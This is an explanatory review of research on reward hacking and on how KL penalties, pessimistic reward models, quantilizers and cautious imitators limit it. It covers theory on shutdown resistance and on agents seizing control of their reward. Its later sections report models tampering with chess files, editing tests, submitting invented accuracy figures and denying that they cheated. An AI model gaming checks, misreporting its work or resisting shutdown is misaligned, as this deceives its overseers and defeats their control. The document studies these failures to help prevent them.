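Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. To stop the reward model from overrating unfamiliar responses, they had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Training then lowered that response's score relative to an ordinary response, but the reward model still had to predict people's recorded preferences, so a score could stay high only if those preferences supported it.

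They tested the method on a small language model (about a billion parameters) that summarized online posts. A larger AI model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the small model's summary, with the KL divergence from the base policy in parentheses.

| Reward model | Trained with a KL penalty | Trained without one |
|---|---|---|
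| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

A model that only imitated human summaries won 25.6 percent of the time. With the ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty ruined the summaries. With the pessimistic one, adding the penalty made the results worse. Without it, the model moved very far from its base policy and still wrote good summaries, so distance alone doesn't show that a model is gaming its reward.

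However, the advantage over ordinary training with a penalty was only 0.6 percentage points, and the judge was an AI model that may have blind spots. Pessimism also can't correct errors that the preference data support. If people reliably prefer flattering answers, a pessimistic reward model will still reward flattery. The method's safety depends on human judgments, and only indirectly on human behavior.

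Developers can also limit selection when a model answers, without further training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, draw many samples and, rather than always keeping the highest-scoring one, choose among those that score above a threshold, with probability proportional to how far each exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, a sample that scores 0.9 is twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.7. The original tests used 8,192 samples. The method did poorly when Xu and colleagues tried it with 64, though they suspect that the small number put it at a disadvantage. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring sample (best-of-n), but first lowers the scores of samples that look atypical.

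Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, apply pessimism to an agent that acts in the world over a long period. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. Suppose L is 100 and the agent's usual routine earns 0.9. A new trick that promises a reward of 1, but has a probability p of earning −100, is worth trying only if

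(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) > 0.9

which requires p to be below about one in 1,000. Whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over, who may be a human operator or a trusted AI system. The mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have risked.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also proved that it will never cause an event that a sufficiently simple program could recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. This would stop many reward hacks, but not those that take a long program to describe or that a mentor has already found.

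The agent's safety depends on its mentors, who must also be available for a long time. In the schedule used for the proof, the mentors' share of control shrinks slowly. If each reward counts 1 percent less than the one before, the mentors are still in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step.

### Can a modest goal still cause conflict?

Critics of these designs argue that maximizing isn't the main problem. People would still object to a machine whose goal was to make a few trillion paperclips and no more. They would shut it down if they found out, so its most reliable plan may be to make sure they can't. The same could happen with a smaller goal if people might interrupt it.

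SatisfIA's researchers agree that conflicting goals are a serious problem and present their design as only one ingredient of safety. They think a machine should refuse a task like making trillions of paperclips, and that people should approve the plans of the most powerful systems. They also want the machine to aim for a probability of success well below 100 percent. If its target is 95 percent and it would succeed that often without resisting its operators, resisting them gains it nothing. But the target alone doesn't forbid resistance, so the safety criteria have to forbid it.

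Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, showed more generally that decision rules tend to seek power if they pursue different outcomes when their goal changes. These rules include satisficing and some forms of quantilizing. They tend to seek power because staying in operation usually keeps more outcomes within reach than shutting down does.

Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to the four outcomes, and a maximizer stays on under 18 of them. A satisficer that accepts the two highest-scoring outcomes and picks one at random stays on just as often. Under 12 of the assignments, the shutdown outcome is acceptable, and the satisficer shuts down half the time. Under the other 12 it always stays on, so overall it stays on 75 percent of the time.

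SatisfIA's researchers reply that this kind of counting seems to assume an agent that picks plans at random from a set, whereas theirs selects plans for safety. The counting also gives every outcome equal weight, although people bring about some outcomes more often than others. If people would accept shutdown 99 times in 100, a quantilizer based on them with q = 0.1 will resist shutdown at most 10 percent of the time, whatever its goal. Turner's result is therefore a good argument against satisficers with no human base policy, but a much weaker one against systems that start from imitation.

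### Do language models stop at "enough"?

People usually stop when a job is done, and a model that copies them learns to end a text roughly where a writer would. Few experiments have tested whether today's assistants still do this.

BioBlue, a set of tests published in 2025, gave language models simple long-running tasks inspired by biology and economics, such as keeping a quantity near a healthy level. A model that treats more as better fails such a task. The developers reported systematic failures that resembled runaway optimization, even in models that had handled the task well at first.

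*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) tested six models on a task with no set finishing point. Each model started with an empty prompt and repeatedly revised its own standing instructions, with three runs in each of three modes, including one aimed at improvement and one at happiness. In every run, Anthropic's two Claude models wrote a short prompt and stopped changing it within a few revisions. GPT-4o almost never stopped revising, although its prompt hardly grew. Grok 4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to keep adding words, Grok mostly when the aim was improvement and GPT-5.1 mostly when it was happiness.

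The models had the same tools and starting conditions, so the differences come from the models. But nobody told them how much revision was enough, so a model that kept revising was not overshooting a target. All six had been through reward training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that training from those of imitation.

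## Does a penalty for leaving the base policy preserve the protection?

Reward fine-tuning takes an imitator and searches for behavior that scores well, which is the kind of search that the argument for imitation rules out. Developers can restrain it with a penalty for leaving the base policy. Training then maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(new ‖ base)

where β (the Greek letter beta) is the price of each nat of divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the people it copied. With a β of zero, it is an ordinary maximizer.

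The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. Let B(a) be the base policy's probability of taking action a, P(a) the new policy's, and r(a) the proxy reward. If the new policy shifts a tiny amount of probability from one action to another, it gains the difference in reward and pays β times the difference in ln(P(a) / B(a)). At the best policy no such shift helps, so r(a) − β × ln(P(a) / B(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for P(a) gives

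P(a) = B(a) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a coding assistant's base policy has one chance in a million of choosing a reward hack that earns 1 point, while every other action earns 0.5. The table shows what the best policy does as the penalty weakens.

| β | How often the policy chooses the hack | KL(new ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
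| 0.05 | 2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.036 | 52% | 6.5 nats |
| 0.025 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

The change is abrupt. A developer who tests the assistant at β = 0.1 will almost never see the hack, but at β = 0.025 the assistant uses it almost every time. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty strong enough for one reward may be too weak for another. A quantilizer avoids this problem because its limit on each action doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

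Rarity also gives limited protection, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the hack is. Always choosing a one-in-a-million hack incurs a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the hack were a thousand times rarer under the base policy, the penalty would rise by only 6.9 nats. Protection is complete only for actions with a base probability of exactly zero, because no finite reward can offset an infinite penalty.

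### How far can a model move before the score misleads?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a model meets the true goal as it moves away from its base policy. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on that model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimized a language model against these proxies.

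The gold reward rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting value at d = a / b, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

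Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a larger language model as for a smaller one.

The penalty let the model reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A small, targeted change can alter a model's behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence, so the same divergence can correspond to very different changes in behavior.

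Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for a bias toward long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

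How large a divergence is worth allowing depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that the improvement in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons. A budget much larger than ln M adds risk without adding benefit. A thousand comparisons would support about 7 nats and a million about 14, ignoring constants. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

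By this rule, a million comparisons justify a budget of about 14 nats, which is also enough to make a one-in-a-million hack certain. The rule doesn't account for such hacks because Aouad and colleagues assume that response quality follows a bell curve, with no rare catastrophes. Like Gao and colleagues, they measure average quality, and the budget that is best for average quality could still be unsafe.

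### When the reward contains enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis of Goodhart's law, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors in the proxy become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but no more true value than the base policy.

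Such a policy copies the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally takes an action with a hugely inflated score. For example, suppose it takes actions with errors above t with probability 10 / t. This adds about 10 points or more to the average proxy reward, whatever the value of t. The next table shows the policy's KL divergence from the base policy when the base policy's errors exceed t with probability 1 / t³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

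| Error above | How often the new policy takes such actions | Cost if heavy-tailed | Cost if light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, exploiting larger errors takes less divergence from the base policy. Larger errors are so much more valuable that the policy needs to exploit them only rarely, and their base probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset this. In the light-tailed case, the required divergence stays at about 10 nats.

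The penalty works well if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if the true value is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. They give an example where the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on ordinary responses. If those errors are large enough, the top scores go to ordinary responses that the proxy overrated, and selecting harder can't find excellent ones.

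To see which case applies in practice, they measured the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found no way to raise the reward much while staying close to the base policy. Using the search's best string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, while adding over 13 nats of divergence from the base policy.

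These tests measured the whole reward rather than its error, which nobody can observe directly, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The tests also don't explain Gao and colleagues' results, since independent, light-tailed errors would not have made the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value were related in those experiments. They also say that their catastrophic policies are only some of the high-scoring ones, and that training may not find them.

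Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, although a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. A pass/fail test already has a cap. But the reward in the first example was also capped, and the assistant still hacked almost every time once the penalty was weak enough.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

These results all assume that the base policy, from which the penalty measures distance, is acceptable. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when that policy only approximately imitates people the developers trust. Imitation training keeps KL(human ‖ imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(new ‖ imitator) small, but KL(new ‖ human) can still be large.

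For example, an imitator that tampers with tests once in 1,000 attempts is still an excellent copy of programmers who never tamper. A new policy that tampers half the time has a KL divergence of only 2.8 nats from that imitator, but an infinite divergence from the programmers.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal learner, more training data doesn't do enough to remove the imitator's mistake. Their learner averages the predictions of all programs that fit the demonstrators' behavior, giving shorter programs more weight. In situations it has never seen, it has to assign at least a small probability to a range of behaviors, and reward training can exploit these small probabilities.

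The proof takes any program that predicts people well and adds a clause that makes it do whatever earns a near-maximal reward once some event E has happened. E can be any event that has not happened yet, such as the first task of a new decade. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot raise the original's weight relative to the modified one. The modified program starts with less weight only because it is longer. If the clause takes Δ extra bits, the modified programs have at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight when E first happens.

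A policy that starts maximizing reward at that moment therefore pays at most

ln(2^Δ) ≈ 0.69 × Δ nats

for the rest of its life. If Δ were 100 bits, the price would be about 69 nats. Spread over a million tokens, that is 0.00007 nats per token. The policy can copy people at no cost while it waits for E, so it can save its whole budget until then.

Extra data makes a difference only by leaving fewer simple events still to come. Their number falls very slowly, because some moments in the distant future are easy to describe, such as step 10 to the power of 10 billion. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

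The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of how people reward it. The agent would also need to be clever enough to find a way to do this. Δ may not be small either, because the clause must describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and Cohen and colleagues find the length of this last part hard to interpret. Real networks also don't average over every possible program, so the theorem is a warning about the direction better predictors might take.

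Other measures of distance, such as total variation distance, can be worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest gap in probability, used earlier to limit an imperfect copy's risk of catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could spend 10 percent of its choices on a hack that the person would use one time in a million, or even on an action that the person would never take. A KL penalty would forbid the second kind of action.

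### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, as the base policy. They had it write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. After each reply from the student, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward.

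The researchers first tried the standard formula, which applies a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence from the base policy. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They switched to a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built the policy so that it couldn't exceed this.

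With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and each empty reply earned half a point because it counted as neutral. Short turns left room for many replies in a 256-token conversation, so the half points added up. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for complete silence, but the teacher used almost all of it to move in that direction.

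GPT-3.5 compared the resulting conversations in pairs. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats and Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20 nats and Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 20 nats and 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern certain if its base probability is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, but they could not measure its distance from real teachers.

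Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same total divergence budget left silence at least as common as before. A small divergence per token is therefore not reassuring, because an agent may need only a few high-divergence tokens to settle into a pattern that Mixtral then continues. Over 10,000 tokens, an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats.

The experiment doesn't test an important step of the theory. In the theorem, the dangerous behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple regardless of reward and probably scored well because of a quirk in the sentiment score. The teacher also wasn't waiting for an unprecedented event, and its silence was condescending but far from catastrophic. The experiment does show that reward training can find a simple, unhelpful pattern in an imitator and make it dominant with a small KL budget.

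### Why imitation can be safe when this is not

Cohen and Hutter also wrote the defense of pure imitation discussed earlier, and the two positions are compatible. An imitator that gives a disastrous pattern one chance in a million will produce it about that often. But if the pattern earns a high reward, training for reward can make it common.

Cohen and Hutter think the difference also makes intelligence more reassuring in an imitator than in a reward maximizer. People often object that a machine clever enough to take over the world should understand what its designers want. Cohen and Hutter reply that a reward maximizer may understand this but still chooses actions for their reward. They think a similar objection works for an imitator, because one that clever should also be able to tell a human plan from an optimal one, and its training rewards it for choosing the human plan.

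### A base policy that asks for help

One remedy is to keep the penalty and use the cautious imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of human behavior. If programmers never tamper with tests under one of those explanations, the imitator gives tampering a probability of zero, and no reward can then make up for the penalty.

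As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. For any new policy, therefore,

KL(new ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(new ‖ demonstrator)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the real people. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I mightn't do" with "don't do anything I wouldn't do". The agent must also be free to stop and ask for help, because the cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than 1.

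The parameter α sets how unlikely an explanation must be before the imitator ignores it. If the true explanation starts with weight w, the probability that the imitator never ignores it is at least 1 − α / w. For example, if w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, that probability is at least 99 percent. The designers have to guess w because they don't know the true explanation.

In a small simulation, the imitator stood in for a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million candidate explanations of how the agent chose. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,000 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of them.

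The proven limits are much weaker than this result. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda add up the cube of the probability of asking for help at every step, and prove that the total stays below

(number of possible actions) × (24 / w + 12) / α³

With two actions and the figures above, this is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for longer than anyone could use it. The limit on dangerous events is also loose. With the same figures, it gives no useful bound for a run of 1,000 steps unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is extremely small, so it is informative mainly for things the demonstrator would never do.

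Nobody can yet build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Its guarantee also requires one of the explanations to describe the demonstrator exactly. Developers could train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same explanation.

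Avoiding everything a person might never do also limits what a policy can achieve. Curing a disease may require steps that no researcher has ever taken, and the policy could reject those steps along with the dangerous ones. The authors expect their design to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but they have no plan for making full use of a much more capable system.

### Penalizing situations instead of actions

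A policy can also stay close to its base policy at every step and still produce a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated program that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, while the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. An optimized policy saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Each dose is close to what the base policy would give, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

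One proposal is to penalize changes in how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there, using the chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of the KL divergence. χ² is calculated by dividing the new policy's share of time in each situation by the base policy's share, averaging this ratio over the situations the new policy visits, and subtracting 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it gives a much smaller penalty when a rare situation becomes more common. Raising a situation's share of time from one in a million to 1 percent adds 0.08 nats to KL but about 100 units to χ².

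Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. If G is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

For example, let r be 0.6 and G be 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula allows a loss of up to one standard deviation, so the policy may be worse than its base. The paper also proves that almost none of the penalties that depend only on actions can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

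They tested the idea on five tasks, each with a proxy that can be hacked. In the traffic task, for example, self-driving cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. In the gardening task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table shows the true reward for each method at the best penalty strength they found. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

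| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than its base policy on all five tasks. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage, but the agent hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than it in the insulin task. With the χ² penalty, the agent improved on the base policy in every task. Its insulin score was close to the −43.4 it achieved when trained directly on the true reward.

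The methods differ least for the chatbot, and that difference is within the variation between runs. A chatbot that gives a single response takes only one action, so penalizing its actions and penalizing its situations are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because small changes at each step can lead to very different situations.

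The table probably overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because choosing the best strength requires knowing the true reward, and designers normally don't know it. The formula suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which designers would have to estimate. For the penalty on situations, the researchers also had to train a second network to estimate how far the agent had moved, and that network can be wrong.

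The heavy-tailed exploit would incur a far larger penalty under χ². In the earlier table, taking actions with errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases produced a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence would be about 100,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that simply applying the KL penalty to situations would not have this effect.

Neither change fixes a flawed base policy. If an imitator visits a dangerous situation more often than people would, a penalty for differing from the imitator won't discourage the agent from visiting it just as often. The guarantee also concerns average reward, so it can hold even if the agent occasionally does something disastrous.

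## What has reward training done to real language models?

In 2025, an online forum user asked why AI systems seemed less like Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump than they used to. Game-playing programs of the 2010s, like the one that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners, often found bizarre ways to score points. Language models seemed to do this much less. The user suggested three possible causes: the models were larger, they had learned to imitate people, or modern reinforcement learning used better objectives.

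One participant focused on the training objectives. Since about 2015, popular training methods have limited how much a policy's probabilities can change in one update. The participant argued that a model rewarded for leading people out of a burning building by the front door will get better at that, and shouldn't start blowing up buildings unless something similar has worked for it before. Another participant replied that penalizing changes in probability mostly keeps a model's sentences natural and does little to restrain its long-term plans, so the model can still write good paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should hack the reward.

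Some arithmetic supports the reply. PPO, a widely used training method from 2017, gives no extra credit for raising an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, often 20 percent. But it measures each increase from the probability just before that update, so successive increases multiply. Since 1.2⁷² is about 500,000, an action with a probability of one in a million could reach 50 percent after 72 updates.

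A stronger restraint is that the model learns only from what it tries. An action with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 10 percent chance of turning up in 100,000 attempts. Imitation helps because a language model starts with human habits and mostly tries things people do, whereas a program that starts with random moves can stumble on almost anything. But imitation offers little protection against tricks that people know well. Programmers have often written about making a test pass without fixing the code, so a model trained on their text will probably try it eventually.

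### Which recipes keep the KL penalty?

The KL penalty compares the new policy with a fixed base policy, unlike the limit on each update. Published recipes differ on whether to include it. GRPO, a 2024 method for training reasoning models, generates a group of responses to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Its original formula includes the penalty.

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the KL penalty when it trained R1-Zero, a model released in January 2025, by applying rewards directly to a pretrained model. It also kept a penalty for its V3.2 model later that year, but found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty, and the French company Mistral removed it when training its reasoning model Magistral.

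Developers who drop the penalty usually argue that a model has to move far from its base policy to learn to reason at length. This argument is strongest where a program can check answers exactly, because the reward then contains fewer errors for the model to exploit. Companies that sell closed models seldom publish such details, so outsiders generally can't tell whether the leading models of 2026 were trained with a penalty, or how strong it was.

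### How much of the base policy survives?

Reward-trained models can stay close to their base policies even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by imitating example solutions, and others learned from a pass/fail reward with no KL penalty. When both kinds did equally well on the new task, the reward-trained copies kept more of their earlier abilities.

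To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran many versions of the experiment on a small image-recognition network. KL(base ‖ new), measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71 percent. Reward training stayed closer to the base policy because it learns from the model's own outputs and so strengthens solutions the model already produces. Imitation pulls the model toward the examples it is given, even if the model would rarely produce them itself. When the small network was trained to imitate the set of correct labels closest to its base policy, imitation caused even less forgetting than reward training.

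The closest way to earn the reward isn't always the honest way. Suppose a coding assistant's base policy corrects the leap-year rule in 30 percent of attempts, changes the test in 1 percent, and fails in the rest. The policy that always passes while staying as close as possible to this one, measured by KL(new ‖ base), keeps the two successful actions in their original proportions. It changes the test with probability

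0.01 / (0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 3%

Now suppose the bug is so hard that the base policy corrects it only once in 1,000 attempts, but still changes the test in 1 percent. The same calculation gives

0.01 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

In both cases, the new policy has changed no more than it had to. In the second case, the assistant cheats most of the time because honest work so rarely succeeds.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the predictions of reward-trained models and their base model at each token of text the trained models wrote. The team used two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with DAPO and the other with a more tightly constrained recipe called SimpleRL. The predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. Training the same base model to imitate example solutions changed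 its predictions at far more positions.

The team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They had one model write solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but took some tokens from the other model at positions where the two models' predictions differed most. The table shows the effect on accuracy for the 2024 problems.

| Model writing most of the solution | Tokens taken from the other model | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
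|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.9% from SimpleRL | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | 5% from base | 26% | about 8% |
| Base | 7.8% from DAPO | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | 10.1% from base | 45% | about 8% |

The few changed tokens therefore account for nearly all the improvement. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader, and the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. Reward training mainly shifted probability among continuations that the base model ranked highly.

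A few changed tokens were also enough in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Once the teacher's silence had begun, the base model itself continued it. The Qwen team studied mathematics and did not look for hacks, but its results fit the claim in the forum reply that natural-sounding text can lead to a hack.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reward training, also found that the training mostly sharpened abilities the model already had. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about 3 points. The model had become more reliable at finding its best solutions without learning to solve a wider range of problems, and the same process can make a model more reliable at cheating.

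### How often do current models hack?

In 2025 and 2026, many evaluators gave models tasks with loopholes and counted how often the models used them. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they had no chance of beating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. It never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of its 123 runs. A model that faithfully imitated human players would nearly always have played on and lost.

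Telling a model not to cheat may make little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI overview, reproduces 2025 results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The hacking rate was 80 percent with the original instructions, still 80 percent when they included "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent when they asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. In early 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode in about 80 percent of its attempts.

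In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents raised their scores without doing better work in 73.8 percent of runs on one set of tasks and 46.8 percent on another. The gap between score and real performance widened as agents took more steps, as Goodhart's law predicts for a longer search.

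Evaluators often choose tasks that tempt models to cheat, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Rogero also describes a study in which the research organization Transluce examined coding sessions with real users. Transluce found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, but it classed just under 2 percent of sessions as severe.

### Comparing models before and after

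A high hacking rate alone doesn't show whether reward training caused it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. The models could do the tasks honestly or take shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example responses after pretraining, took shortcuts 0.6 percent of the time. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reward training, took them 13.9 percent of the time, even though its training included a KL penalty.

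One task required R1-Zero to train a small model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. It described this as producing a valid submission in the time available. The comparison with V3 is only suggestive, because the two models differ in everything after pretraining. The sample was also small. Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, so V3's 0.6 percent may represent just one exploit.

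*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three models through training on a task that allowed cheating. The models first imitated a filtered set of synthetic examples and then received reward training. On a different set of programming problems, the hacking rate rose from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though some of the increase came from the imitation stage. The effect of reward training is clearer in Qwen3-8B, which was still hacking only 3 percent of the time after imitation but reached 17 percent after reward training.

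Ordinary reward training doesn't always have this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied two models that researchers had first trained to have a particular character, one from assigned rules and the other from rules grounded in values. The study tested both models on programming problems whose requirements contradict each other, so a program can pass only by cheating. The table compares ordinary training on coding tasks with training that rewarded hacks.

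| Model's character based on | Hacking after ordinary training | Hacking after training that rewarded hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules grounded in values | 6.4% | 13% |

On a second test of this kind, ordinary training, which didn't reward hacks, reduced hacking. But it also made both models lie more often on a separate honesty test. The rate rose from about 18 or 19 percent to 25 percent in the first model and 23 percent in the second.

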